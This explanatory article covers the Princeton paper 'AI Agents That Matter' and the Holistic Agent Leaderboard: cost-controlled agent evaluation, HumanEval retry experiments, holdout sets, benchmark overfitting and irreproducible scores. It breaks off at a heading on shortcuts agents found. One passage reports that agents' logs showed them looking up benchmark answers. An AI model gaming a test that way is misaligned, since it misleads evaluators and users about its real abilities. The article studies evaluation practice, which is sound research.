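# "AI Agents That Matter": the Princeton critique of AI agent benchmarks

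## What did the Princeton group criticise, and what did it build afterwards?

*AI Agents That Matter* is a paper about how researchers test AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses and takes actions, such as running code or using a website, to complete a task. Five researchers at Princeton University (Sayash Kapoor, Benedikt Stroebl, Zachary Siegel, Nitya Nadgir and Arvind Narayanan) released it as a preprint in July 2024, and a journal published a revised version in May 2025. They argued that the usual tests rewarded agents that were too expensive, fitted the test better than the real task, and produced results other people could not reproduce. Members of the group then built their own testing system, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), and in 2025 used it to test nine language models on nine sets of tasks.

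### One coding task, from prompt to score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. HumanEval, the benchmark at the centre of the group's early work, consists of 164 short programming problems. Suppose one problem asks for a function that returns the longest word in a list, or the earliest of the longest words if there is a tie. The prompt contains that description and an example test, in which the function should return "horse" when given "cat, horse, mouse". The score depends on further tests that are not in the prompt.

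A language model on its own gets each prompt once and writes code once. Its accuracy is the share of the 164 problems for which that code passes the scoring tests.

An agent can try again before submitting its answer. It consists of a model and a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control code that turn the model into an agent. Suppose the model's first attempt handles ties wrongly and returns "mouse". The scaffold runs the code on the example test, detects the failure, and sends the code back to the model to fix. The second version returns "horse", so the scaffold submits it. The scoring tests run only after that. One of them might use an empty list, which the example didn't cover, and if the code crashes on it, the agent gets no credit for the problem.

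Scaffolds of the time differed mainly in what they did after a failure. LDB had the model debug its code, Reflexion had it write down what went wrong before trying again, and LATS explored alternative solutions. A rollout is one attempt by one agent at one task, and a harness is the software that runs the rollouts and records the results. Leaderboards usually rank entries by accuracy alone. The HumanEval leaderboard on the website Papers With Code listed agents that had made many attempts at a problem alongside models that had made one.

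### Why testing an agent is different

Older AI textbooks define an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which includes a thermostat. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) treats being an agent as a matter of degree instead of adding a new definition. It collects, from existing definitions, the properties that make a system more of an agent. Some concern the environment and the goal: the setting is complex, and nobody has told the system how to reach the goal. Others concern supervision: a user gives instructions in ordinary language and then mostly leaves the system alone. The rest concern design, such as using tools, planning, and letting the model decide what happens next. By these criteria, the word-list agent is barely an agent, because its scaffold determines nearly every step, while a system that books flights on a live website is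 much more of one.

Methods for testing language models fit a system less well the further along the scale it sits. In a language model test, the model receives text and returns text, and the order of the questions makes no difference. An agent can change its environment, so earlier tasks can affect later ones. WebArena, a benchmark built on copies of real websites, includes a copy of the forum Reddit that limits how often a user may post, so an agent can fail a posting task simply because it has just done several others.

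Agents also make many more calls to the model, sometimes hundreds or thousands for one task. The developers of SWE-Agent, which fixes software bugs, capped its spending at $4 per task. The benchmark they used, SWE-bench, has more than 2,000 tasks, and Kapoor and colleagues calculated that one full run could cost over $8,000. Few groups will pay for five runs to measure how much the score varies, and agent results rarely came with error bars.

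An agent's score depends on both its model and its scaffold. If a new agent tops a leaderboard, the reason might be a better model, a clever scaffold, or a scaffold that just retries more often, and the ranking alone doesn't show which.

### From newsletter essay to journal article

The work began with *AI leaderboards are no longer useful*, an essay Kapoor, Stroebl and Narayanan published on 30 April 2024 in AI Snake Oil, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter. It reported what they had learned from about $2,000 of experiments, mostly on HumanEval. They wanted researchers to stop ranking agents by accuracy and start plotting accuracy against cost. The agents worth considering form the plot's Pareto frontier, which means that no other agent, or random mixture of agents, beats them on both accuracy and cost. The essay also discussed the difficulty of reproducing published scores. They applied the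 cost argument only to agents, as they thought cost was not the main problem with leaderboards for bare models.

Siegel and Nadgir joined as authors for the preprint, dated 2 July 2024. The preprint mainly added an argument about shortcuts in benchmarks, which the essay had hardly touched, and an experiment in designing agents for low cost as well as accuracy. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their announcement, *New paper* (2024), that plots of cost against accuracy had become increasingly common in the two months since the essay. They gave no count, so this is best taken as their impression.

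The paper makes five claims:

1. Evaluations of agents must control for cost, because calling a model again and again can raise accuracy without any advance in design.
2. Developers can build better agents by optimising accuracy and cost together.
3. Model evaluation, which asks the scientific question of which model or training method is better, needs different benchmarks from downstream evaluation, which helps someone choose a system to use in a product.
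4. Many benchmarks let agents take shortcuts, and the remedy is a holdout set (test tasks kept from developers) that differs more from the known tasks the more general the agent is meant to be.
5. Agent evaluations lack common standards, which makes published results hard to reproduce and tends to inflate them.

Kapoor and colleagues held benchmark developers mainly responsible for the problems in claims 4 and 5. In the case of shortcuts, they argued that building one benchmark without loopholes is much easier than inspecting every agent tested on it.

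The peer-reviewed version of *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. It kept all five claims and the main experimental results, but made two substantive changes.

The survey of holdout sets grew from 17 benchmarks in the preprint to 33 in the journal version. It used a lenient standard, under which a benchmark passed if it had a suitable holdout set or a stated intention to create one. In the preprint 5 of the 17 passed, and in the journal version 8 of the 33 did. The number with no holdout set and no stated plan to make one rose from 7 to 17. The authors drew on collections in other papers and benchmarks they already knew, rather than sampling at random, so the change is not evidence that benchmarks were getting worse. To their credit, the longer survey includes their own CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents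 can reproduce the computations in scientific papers. Its held-out papers come from the same disciplines as its training papers, and the authors note that papers from other disciplines would be ideal.

The other change concerns "System 2" methods, which here means planning, reflection and debugging. The term comes from psychology, where it refers to slow, deliberate thinking. The preprint had a heading about the "lack of evidence" that these methods were responsible for gains in accuracy, which the journal version changed to a "lack of clarity" about where the gains come from. By then OpenAI had released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged its "impressive gains" and cited tests by the research group Epoch AI in which o1 beat the older GPT-4o, even when GPT-4o could retry and reflect and the comparison took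 computing costs into account.

The group conceded more than the change of heading suggests. It had originally doubted the value of reflection imposed by a scaffold, and its HumanEval results still support that doubt. But o1 was good evidence that deliberation can beat simple retrying when developers train it into the model. The group did not revise the abstract's claim that the research community has reached "mistaken conclusions about the sources of accuracy gains", which is stronger than the revised passage supports.

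### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Both versions of "AI Agents That Matter" call for a standard framework for testing agents. Language models already had such frameworks, including Stanford's HELM and EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, but these were not made for systems that browse websites and run code. The Princeton group had mentioned in April 2024 that it was working on one for agents. The framework, called HAL, arrived in October 2025 with a paper whose 31 authors include all five from the earlier paper. The machine-learning conference ICLR accepted the HAL paper for 2026.

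HAL is built around an open-source harness, described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026). A developer wraps an agent in a single Python function that accepts a task and returns a response. The harness takes the tasks from the benchmark and runs the agent on a local computer, in a software container or on a rented virtual machine. It records each call the agent makes to a language model and scores the response by the benchmark's rules. Because the harness can run hundreds of virtual machines at once, an evaluation that used to take weeks takes hours.

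In HAL, the scaffold runs separately from the benchmark's own software. This makes fair comparison possible, because a researcher can keep the scaffold fixed and change the model, or the reverse. Such comparisons were rare before HAL, and only two of the nine benchmarks in the study had ever been used to test four or more of the chosen models with the same scaffold.

The harness measures cost by counting tokens (the chunks of text by which providers charge) and converting them to dollars at listed prices. Users can update the prices so that old results stay usable when prices change, as the 2024 paper requested. But the harness can't ensure that the models stay the same. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced the model behind an unchanged name without telling anyone, and that reselling services could supply differently compressed versions of the same model. Two runs with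 identical settings may therefore test different models or versions.

The group also publishes the logs, about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls from the 2025 study. The files are encrypted to keep scrapers from adding benchmark answers to future models' training data, but anyone can download the decryption script. Outsiders normally see only an agent's score on a leaderboard, but with the logs they can check how the agent earned it. When the group searched the logs, it found agents that had looked up the benchmark answers.

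To choose benchmarks for the study, the group surveyed 30 of them and picked nine, in four fields:

| Field | Benchmark | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | Online Mind2Web | Operate changing web pages, such as shop filters |
| | AssistantBench | Complete errands that take several steps online |
| | GAIA | Answer questions that need both search and reasoning |
| Scientific research | CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduce the computations in published papers |
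| | ScienceAgentBench | Analyse and plot data |
| | SciCode | Program scientific algorithms |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix real bugs reported on GitHub |
| | USACO | Solve competition programming problems |
| Customer service | TAU-bench Airline | Handle airline customers' requests using a database |

Cybersecurity was on the original list of fields, but its benchmarks were too hard to connect to the harness. The nine models ranged from the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the group ran some of them at two levels of reasoning effort. Most benchmarks had a specialised scaffold from earlier research. On three of them, the group also ran its own general-purpose scaffold to measure how much specialisation helped.

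The group ran 21,730 rollouts for about $40,000, or roughly $1.84 each, but the cost per rollout varied widely. It left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because it expected those runs to cost about $20,000, which was over its budget, and tested the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 instead.

HAL addresses the complaints about cost and standards much more fully than the one about shortcuts. It runs benchmarks that other people designed, with whatever holdout sets those benchmarks have. In the group's 2025 survey, for example, TAU-bench had no holdout set, only a plan to add new tasks. Reading the logs can reveal a shortcut after an agent has taken it, but doesn't remove it from the benchmark.

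The project's backers include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and several Princeton programmes, according to the *SAgE* page of the group's agent-evaluation team at Princeton University. OpenAI and Google, two of the companies HAL ranks, have given it free use of their models for testing. This matters because HAL is presented as a third-party leaderboard, though its open code and logs make favouritism easier to catch.

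By November 2026, Princeton University's *HAL* site listed 26,597 rollouts. It still covered nine benchmarks, one of which, CORE-Bench, the group had declared solved. The group had also stopped adding new models while it worked on measuring reliability, meaning how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely an agent performs. In the HAL paper, it had planned two years of updates with new models and benchmarks, and had complained that other leaderboards often lacked the latest models. HAL now lacks them too. The top entries on its front page are models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and don't show what the best agents can do today.

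## Why should a benchmark report cost as well as accuracy?

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so anyone willing to pay for more attempts can usually get a higher score. Suppose a model solves a programming problem on 40% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The agent needs a way to recognise the successful attempt, and in programming it can use tests. Without such a check, it can take a majority vote over several answers, which also raises accuracy on mathematics, chess and multiple-choice exams.

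Accuracy can keep rising over a very large number of attempts. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of AlphaCode, a 2022 competitive programming system. A problem counted as solved if one of the system's ten best answers was right. By that measure, its accuracy rose from nearly zero with one attempt to over 15% with 1,000 and over 30% with a million. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy alone therefore favours whoever can afford the most attempts.

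### The HumanEval experiment

To see how much of the agents' advantage came from extra attempts, the Princeton group reran LDB, LATS and Reflexion on HumanEval's 164 problems in April 2024. It compared them with three deliberately simple agents. Each of these runs the model's code on the problem's example tests and stops as soon as the code passes:

- **Retry** asks GPT-4 the same question up to five times.
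- **Warming** does the same but raises the temperature, a setting that makes the output more random. It goes from 0 on the first attempt to 0.3 on the next two and 0.5 on the last two.
- **Escalation** starts with the small model Llama-3 8B and moves to a more expensive one after each failure: GPT-3.5, then Llama-3 70B, then GPT-4.

Each agent ran the whole benchmark five times. The table shows its mean accuracy, its lowest and highest accuracy, and the mean cost of one run through all 164 problems. LDB appears several times because it can use one model to write code and another to debug it.

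| Agent | Accuracy | Range | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDB, GPT-4 in both roles | 93.3% | 92.1–94.5 | $6.36 |
| Warming, GPT-4 | 93.2% | 92.1–93.9 | $2.45 |
| Retry, GPT-4 | 92.0% | 91.4–92.7 | $2.51 |
| LDB, GPT-4 writing and GPT-3.5 debugging | 91.0% | 89.0–92.1 | $2.19 |
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% | 87.8–90.9 | $1.93 |
| LATS, GPT-4 | 88.0% | 82.3–91.5 | $134.50 |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 87.8% | 86.0–90.9 | $3.90 |
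| Escalation | 85.0% | 84.1–85.4 | $0.27 |
| LATS, GPT-3.5 | 80.4% | 78.7–83.5 | $9.49 |
| LDB, GPT-3.5 in both roles | 80.2% | 78.7–82.9 | $0.63 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 73.9% | 72.0–76.2 | $0.05 |

Warming did as well as the most accurate agent, LDB with GPT-4 in both roles, for about 39% of the cost. Their scores differed by 0.1 points, or a sixth of a problem. LATS with GPT-4 cost 55 times as much as warming and scored five points lower. It also cost 70 times as much as GPT-4 alone and scored lower.

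Warming costs little because it makes another attempt only when the code fails the example tests, and GPT-4 gets most of these problems right the first time. It solved about six more problems than GPT-4 alone for an extra 52 cents. Escalation saves money by using cheap models for the easy problems. It scores below GPT-4 because a cheap model's wrong program sometimes passes the example tests, so the problem is never passed on to GPT-4.

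The paper generalizes slightly too broadly when it states that Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming. This is true of Reflexion and of LDB with GPT-4 in both roles, but LDB with GPT-4 writing and GPT-3.5 debugging cost less than warming and scored only about two points lower.

The April 2024 models might have been trained on HumanEval's problems, so the group repeated the experiment with June 2023 versions, including a more expensive GPT-4. Warming scored 90.6% for $3.88, while LATS with GPT-4 scored 83.5% for $360.02. The older models could also have been trained on HumanEval, which dates from 2021, but that would help every agent built on the same model.

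### Working out the Pareto frontier

GPT-4 alone looks like a sensible choice at 89.6% for $1.93, since no agent in the table is both cheaper and more accurate. But a developer could also send each problem at random to either escalation or warming. To spend $1.93 on average, the share *w* that goes to warming has to satisfy

0.27 × (1 − *w*) + 2.45 × *w* = 1.93

which gives *w* ≈ 0.76. The expected accuracy of the mixture is then 0.24 × 85.0 + 0.76 × 93.2, or about 91.2%. That beats GPT-4 alone by 1.6 points at the same cost, so GPT-4 alone is not on the frontier. The same calculation rules out LDB with GPT-4 writing and GPT-3.5 debugging. For its $2.19, a mixture gets about 92.2%, against LDB's 91.0%.

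Reporting cost also lets readers work out the price of each improvement. Moving from escalation to warming adds $2.18 and solves about 13 more problems, or 16 cents each, which most buyers would pay. Moving from warming to LDB with GPT-4 in both roles adds $3.91 and solves a sixth of a problem more. If that difference is real, each additional problem costs about $24, which very few buyers would pay.

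The frontier doesn't show how much accuracy is enough. GPT-3.5 by itself is on the frontier only because nothing in the table is cheaper. In a more extreme case, Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, part of HAL, marks as "Pareto optimal" an agent that completed 8.9% of the tasks for $2.05. Someone who needs a paper reproduced has little use for an agent that fails this often, and the $2.05 doesn't include the time spent checking its failures.

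### Spending once to save on every task

Developers can design agents for low cost as well as accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues tried this on HotPotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They used DSPy, a framework that improves an agent's prompt automatically, mainly by adding worked examples. More examples tend to raise accuracy, but the developer pays for the extra text every time the agent runs. DSPy's default methods included up to eight examples and did not account for cost.

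The group's version searched for prompts that were both accurate and short. It varied the number and choice of examples, the temperature, and whether to include formatting instructions. It used 100 questions for the search and 200 others for the test. A question counted as a success when the agent retrieved all the right articles.

With GPT-3.5, cost per question was 53% lower than with DSPy's defaults, and accuracy was 50.9%, compared with 47.0% and 49.5% for the two default methods. With Llama-3 70B, cost was 41% lower, but accuracy was 60.1%, compared with 61.7% and 62.2%. "AI Agents That Matter" describes this as maintaining accuracy, which is fair for a gap of three or four questions out of 200, though the gap may reflect a small real loss.

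The search cost a few dollars. Compared with the simpler DSPy method, which costs almost nothing to set up, it paid for itself after 1,275 questions with GPT-3.5 and 1,332 with Llama-3. Compared with the other method, which also runs a search, it paid for itself almost at once. The experiment is a modest demonstration on one type of task with an easy target to beat, and the group presented it as a starting point.

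### Studying a model and choosing a product

The right measure of cost depends on the purpose of the evaluation. When the purpose is scientific, as in model evaluation, Kapoor and colleagues advise against measuring cost in dollars. Prices change after publication, and a large company may charge less because of its size rather than its model's design. Researchers can instead control for the amount of computing used in training.

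In downstream evaluation, someone choosing a system for a product needs to know its dollar price, and substitutes for that price can mislead. The French company Mistral promoted its Mixtral models with a chart that used "active parameters", the parameters a model uses to process each piece of text, as a stand-in for cost. Mixtral 8x7B looked about as cheap as Meta's Llama 2 13B on that chart, but in June 2024 the hosting company Anyscale charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B.

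A benchmark with correct scores can suit one purpose and mislead for another. NovelQA tests models that can read very long texts. It gives a model a whole novel followed by all the questions about it, an average of about 26. "AI Agents That Matter" compared this approach with retrieval, in which software finds the ten most relevant passages for each question and gives GPT-4 only those. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 67.8% with the whole novel and 67.9% with retrieval, but retrieval cost about half as much over the full benchmark, $52.80 against $99.80.

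The cost difference would be much bigger for a reader with a single question about a new book. By the group's calculation, retrieval would cost about 5 cents and reading the whole novel $1.12, or 22 times as much. Nearly all of the long-text approach's cost comes from reading the novel, and NovelQA spreads that cost over all the questions. That is a reasonable way to test long reading, but a company relying on the benchmark to build a chatbot about books would greatly underestimate the savings from retrieval. The group could afford to run each approach only once, but the cost gap is too large for that to matter.

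### What HAL found about cost

In HAL's 2025 study of nine benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that on average less than a third of the models reached the frontier on each benchmark. The most expensive model reached it on only one. The cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash reached it on seven, more than any other model, but a model can reach the frontier just by having a low price, as GPT-3.5 did on HumanEval.

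Agents with similar scores often had very different costs. On the web benchmark Online Mind2Web, SeeAct with GPT-5 scored 42.3% for $171, while Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% for $1,577. The two agents used different models as well as different scaffolds, so this ninefold gap is a poor example of how much the scaffold matters, although Kapoor and colleagues present it as one.

On the CORE-Bench Hard leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% for $87 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the other scaffolds on the leaderboard, the same model never scored above 42.2%, and it cost between $112 and $169. More often, developers have to choose between higher accuracy and lower cost. Across CORE-Bench Hard and a set of software bugs, specialised scaffolds were more accurate than HAL's general-purpose one in 20 of 24 comparisons, but they also cost more in 20 of 24.

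Paying for longer reasoning didn't reliably help either. The group tested three Claude models with reasoning off and on, and OpenAI's o4-mini at low and high effort. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning didn't improve accuracy. According to the abstract, it reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but those 21 comparisons include ties. Most results also came from single runs, and the Claude models' "high" setting allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. The results are decent evidence that extra reasoning was often a waste of money on these tasks in 2025, but weak evidence that it reduced accuracy.

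HAL's dollar figures are too high wherever providers discount text they have recently processed, as they often do. An agent sends much of the same text to the model at every step, and HAL counts it at full price. Princeton University discloses this on the CORE-Bench Hard page, and the HAL paper reports the same problem for SWE-Agent, the bug-fixing scaffold. The ranking by cost could change if some agents benefit more from the discounts than others.

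### Won't falling prices make this irrelevant?

Today's costs might not matter much if AI gets cheaper quickly enough. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In early 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question. Costs fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter after two years.

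The rate is uncertain. Roodman and Bye warn against treating their numbers as exact, and earlier estimates quoted in *The Price of Progress* (2025) include 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and about threefold on another. Epoch AI's five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, so the trend may not hold for agents that spend hours using websites or writing code.

Even if model prices keep falling, an inefficient agent will still be inefficient. Almost all the spending on both LATS and warming with GPT-4 went on calls to GPT-4, so a price cut would lower both bills and leave the ratio between them about the same. Price changes matter more when agents use different models. The price of o3 fell by 80% after its release, enough to reorder a ranking, so it helps that HAL's users can update its prices. Falling prices are a good reason to date cost figures and keep them updated,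 but they don't justify leaving the figures out.

### Research into what is possible

Some researchers only want to know whether AI can do a task at all. If an agent does something no machine has done before, a large bill doesn't make the result less interesting. Someone studying dangerous abilities may also want to spend heavily, because ordinary tests can understate what models can do. *The Capability Frontier*, a paper listed at the 2026 ICLR conference, argues that scores from a single model run once have this problem, since different models solve different questions and repeated runs can solve more.

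This seems right as an argument against capping what researchers spend, but it doesn't justify leaving the cost unreported. Researchers who propose a new agent design usually claim that the design caused the improvement. Kapoor and colleagues reply that accuracy alone can't show this when simply retrying also raises accuracy. A fair comparison gives the simple agent the same budget as the new one. Cost is also useful in itself for safety research, because many more people can afford a dangerous ability that costs a few dollars than one that costs a million.

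METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sensibly suggests in a 2026 note that the raw score is fine, given a reasonable budget, if spending more barely changes it. If spending more raises the score a lot, the measure has to take spending into account. But researchers have to try several budgets to find out which case they are in.

### Was HumanEval too easy?

GPT-4 alone solved about 147 of the 164 problems, leaving only about 17 where planning, debugging or reflection could improve the score. The example tests also made simple retrying unusually effective. Finding no benefit from more complex methods on such a benchmark is therefore only weak evidence about whether they help with harder tasks.

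The results with GPT-3.5 make this objection stronger. That model failed on about 43 problems, so it had more room to improve, and both LDB and LATS raised its score by more than six points. The group tested retry and warming only with GPT-4, so it couldn't tell whether plain retrying would have helped GPT-3.5 as much as LDB and LATS did. Escalation beat both agents for less money, but partly by calling better models.

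Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint that such methods might work on harder programming tasks. The experiment shows only that LDB, LATS and Reflexion had no clear advantage over retrying with GPT-4 on easy problems, and that their developers hadn't made the comparison that would have revealed this. The o1 result added in the journal version supports reporting cost, because a comparison at equal cost was needed to show that o1's gain came from more than extra computing.

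### How common cost reporting has become

Reporting cost was still unusual in agent evaluations in 2025. The HAL paper compares HAL with six other leaderboards and testing frameworks. Only one, Galileo's leaderboard for tool use, compared costs fully, and one other did so in part. This is a rough guide, because the HAL team chose the six and had an interest in making HAL stand out.

Buyers can now easily find cost figures for language models in general. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, measures the cost per task of the models it ranks. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post from the software company CatalystNeuro, used those figures to estimate that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. It is harder to say whether researchers who publish new agents now routinely report costs, because these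 sources cover leaderboards and price trends, not the papers themselves.

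## Can an agent score well without being able to do the work?

An agent could get 100% on many benchmarks with a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each task with its answer. It would need no skill, and it would fail on any task missing from the list. Anyone who read the agent's code would spot a lookup table, but developers can build knowledge of a test into an agent in subtler ways, sometimes without meaning to. The agent then overfits, which means it does well on the benchmark's tasks in ways that don't carry over to others.

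Agent benchmarks are especially easy to overfit because they typically have only a few hundred tasks, so a developer can look at each failure and write a rule to fix it. Kapoor and colleagues consider this kind of overfitting much more serious than contamination, in which a language model's training data includes test questions. A model may not reproduce an answer from its training data, but a rule written into the scaffold works every time.

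### What to hide from developers

The usual defence is a holdout set, but the right kind depends on what the agent is for. If an agent writes good Python but can't program in any other language, that is fine for a Python assistant but a serious failing in a general programmer. Kapoor and colleagues therefore sort benchmarks into four levels of generality, each with its own kind of holdout set. The last column shows how many of the 17 benchmarks in the 2024 preprint passed their survey.

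| Level | What the agent should handle | What to hold out | Suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | One task under fixed conditions, such as school maths problems | More examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | One task under changing conditions, such as booking flights on a site whose layout may change | Examples from different conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Any task in one field, such as using the web | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
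| General-purpose | Tasks in several fields, such as web browsing and robotics | Whole fields | 0 of 2 |

Mind2Web, a web benchmark, met the paper's standard for a domain-general benchmark because its developers reserved two whole categories of website for testing. ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks, did not meet that standard because its hidden tasks take place in new rooms but belong to the same six types as the known tasks. WebShop, a shopping benchmark, met the standard for a task-specific benchmark because its developers also tried their agents on real sites such as Amazon.

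Of the 12 benchmarks that failed in the preprint, 5 had the wrong kind of holdout set and 7 had none. Of the 25 that failed in the journal version, 8 had the wrong kind and 17 had none. Kapoor and colleagues say that no benchmark without a holdout set had plans to make one, but their own tables list two of these benchmarks, MINT and TAU-bench, as planning to add new tasks. That leaves 5 in the preprint and 15 in the journal version with no plans for either.

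The pass rates depend partly on the researchers' judgment, because many benchmark developers hadn't said how general an agent their test was for. ALFWorld, for example, would have passed if the researchers had classed it as task-specific. The survey also checked whether benchmarks lacked safeguards, not whether agents had overfitted to them. A benchmark without a holdout set can still give accurate scores if nobody tailors an agent to it.

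### STeP and the hardcoded web address

"AI Agents That Matter" cites STeP as an example of an agent that exploited a missing holdout set. STeP led the 2024 leaderboard for WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of six websites, including Reddit, Wikipedia and an online shop. Its 35.8% accuracy was more than double that of the best agent in the original WebArena paper and over ten points higher than its nearest rival's.

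Kapoor and colleagues found that STeP's developers had written instructions for WebArena's specific tasks. Several tasks on the Reddit copy, for example, involve visiting a user's profile. STeP gets there by adding "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address instead of looking for a link. If the site moved its profiles to "/profile/", STeP would land on a missing page. Unlike real sites, WebArena's copies never change, so the benchmark can't expose this weakness. On a real site, a long task may need dozens of such steps, any of which could fail.

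STeP's hardcoded steps would be useless on a website its developers had never seen. The group expects STeP's accuracy to be "drastically lower" on a holdout set of such sites. That is very plausible, but the group reports no test of STeP on a new or altered site, so it is unknown how far its accuracy would fall from 35.8%.

The group also concedes that the design suited the aims of STeP's developers, who wanted to build reusable routines for a fixed set of tasks that they knew in advance. A company that automates the same few jobs on its own internal site might want the same thing. But the score misleads readers who use the leaderboard to find out which agent copes best with the web in general.

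### Scores that other people couldn't reproduce

The posting limit on WebArena's copy of Reddit caused a second problem with STeP's score. It affected 30 of the 129 Reddit tasks in STeP's run, compared with 2 in the run of WebArena's own agent. In one affected task, STeP had to post a question in a Pittsburgh forum about where new drivers could practise. It filled in the form, got a message to wait, and correctly reported that it couldn't finish. STeP's developers logged this as a success.

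The developers also dropped eight tasks, for reasons the group could not establish. These errors probably don't explain STeP's lead, since they would add less than four points even if all 30 affected tasks wrongly counted as successes. But a faulty automatic login made WebArena's own agent fail some Reddit tasks, so the comparison between the two was unfair in STeP's favour.

On HumanEval, the group could compare published scores with those from its cost experiment.

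| System | Published | Mean of five runs | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDB, Reflexion writing and GPT-3.5 debugging | 95.1% | 88.9% | 86.6–91.5 |
| LATS, GPT-4 | 94.4% | 88.0% | 82.3–91.5 |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 91.0% | 87.8% | 86.0–90.9 |
| LDB, GPT-4 writing and GPT-3.5 debugging | 89.6% | 91.0% | 89.0–92.1 |
| LATS, GPT-3.5 | 83.8% | 80.4% | 78.7–83.5 |
| LDB, GPT-3.5 in both roles | 82.9% | 80.2% | 78.7–82.9 |
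| GPT-4 alone, as published with LDB | 75.0% | 89.6% | 87.8–90.9 |

Four of the six agents had published scores above the best of the Princeton group's five runs. LATS's developers had checked some programs against only part of HumanEval's scoring tests, which accounts for about three of the six points by which LATS with GPT-4 fell short. LDB's published score of 95.1% was higher because GPT-4 had written the starting programs, which its paper attributed to GPT-3.5. LDB's developers acknowledged the mistake and said they would correct it.

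The most misleading figure in the table is the 75.0% for GPT-4 alone, because most of LDB's apparent benefit came from this baseline being too low. In the published scores, adding LDB's debugging to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points in the group's runs. The group used a newer GPT-4, but this explains little of the difference, since the June 2023 version scored 86.5% alone and 88.7% with LDB.

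Kapoor and colleagues put much of the blame on the lack of standards, which does explain some of the errors. HumanEval was designed for language models, and three of its 164 problems lack the example tests that these agents need. Reflexion dropped those three problems, LATS dropped them and one more, and LDB added the missing tests, so the three papers reported scores on different versions of HumanEval. But the lack of standards is a weak excuse for the GPT-4 baseline, since Kapoor's group got its 89.6% with a method that LDB's own developers had released.

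### Error bars and shorter tests

A single run of LATS with GPT-4 could have scored anywhere from 82% to 92%, and a reader who saw only one result couldn't tell how much the scores varied. Repeated runs show the spread, but few groups can afford them, and even HAL's results came mostly from single runs.

Small benchmarks also make scores uncertain, because a different selection of tasks would have given a different score. SWE-bench Verified Mini, which HAL uses, has 50 tasks. For an agent that solves half of all such tasks, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 points, so its score could be 14 points too high or too low.

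Testing on fewer tasks doesn't necessarily make this worse, because some tasks contribute very little. If every agent solves a task, or none does, the task can't help to rank them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes running new agents only on tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. The reasoning comes from item response theory, a method for designing exams. If a share *p* of agents solves a task, the information it gives about their ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This product is 0.25 when 50% of agents succeed, 0.21 when 30% or 70% do, and 0.09 when 90% do.

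Ndzomga, who also co-wrote the HAL paper, tested the rule on six of HAL's benchmarks and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The shortened tests ranked agents in nearly the same order as the full ones, with an average correlation of about 0.93 even for agents whose scaffolds weren't used to choose the tasks. Absolute scores were much harder to predict. The rule also requires first running five to ten agents on the full benchmark, and it didn't work on SciCode, where only four tasks fell in the range.

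Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, set a stricter test and got less encouraging results. Huang measured how much of a benchmark someone must run to reach the same verdict on which of two agents is better as they would from running all of it. The test allowed at most 5% wrong verdicts in each direction and at most a quarter of comparisons left undecided, and it required a fair share of tasks from each group. Meeting these conditions took 15% of the tasks in AppWorld, which tests agents on everyday apps, 25% in TAU-bench, and 90% in SWE-bench Verified. For SWE-bench Lite, even 95% wasn't enough.

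The two studies are compatible. Even with a correlation of 0.93, agents ranked next to each other can swap places, and Huang's strictest test counts a lead of a single task as a win. SWE-bench Lite needed fewer tasks when Huang required a lead of five or ten points. Short tests can separate strong agents from weak ones, but they are poor at identifying the best agent when the top scores are close.

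The savings could pay for repeated runs, which would make it possible to report error bars. But a shorter test is easier to overfit. Ndzomga's rule leaves 15 tasks on CORE-Bench Hard, and Ndzomga recommends keeping the chosen tasks fixed until there is reason to change them. A developer who knew which 15 tasks were chosen could score well with a very short lookup table. Both studies treat the full benchmark's results as correct, so a short test that passes their checks can still rank an overfitted agent first.

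### Shortcuts that agents found for themselves

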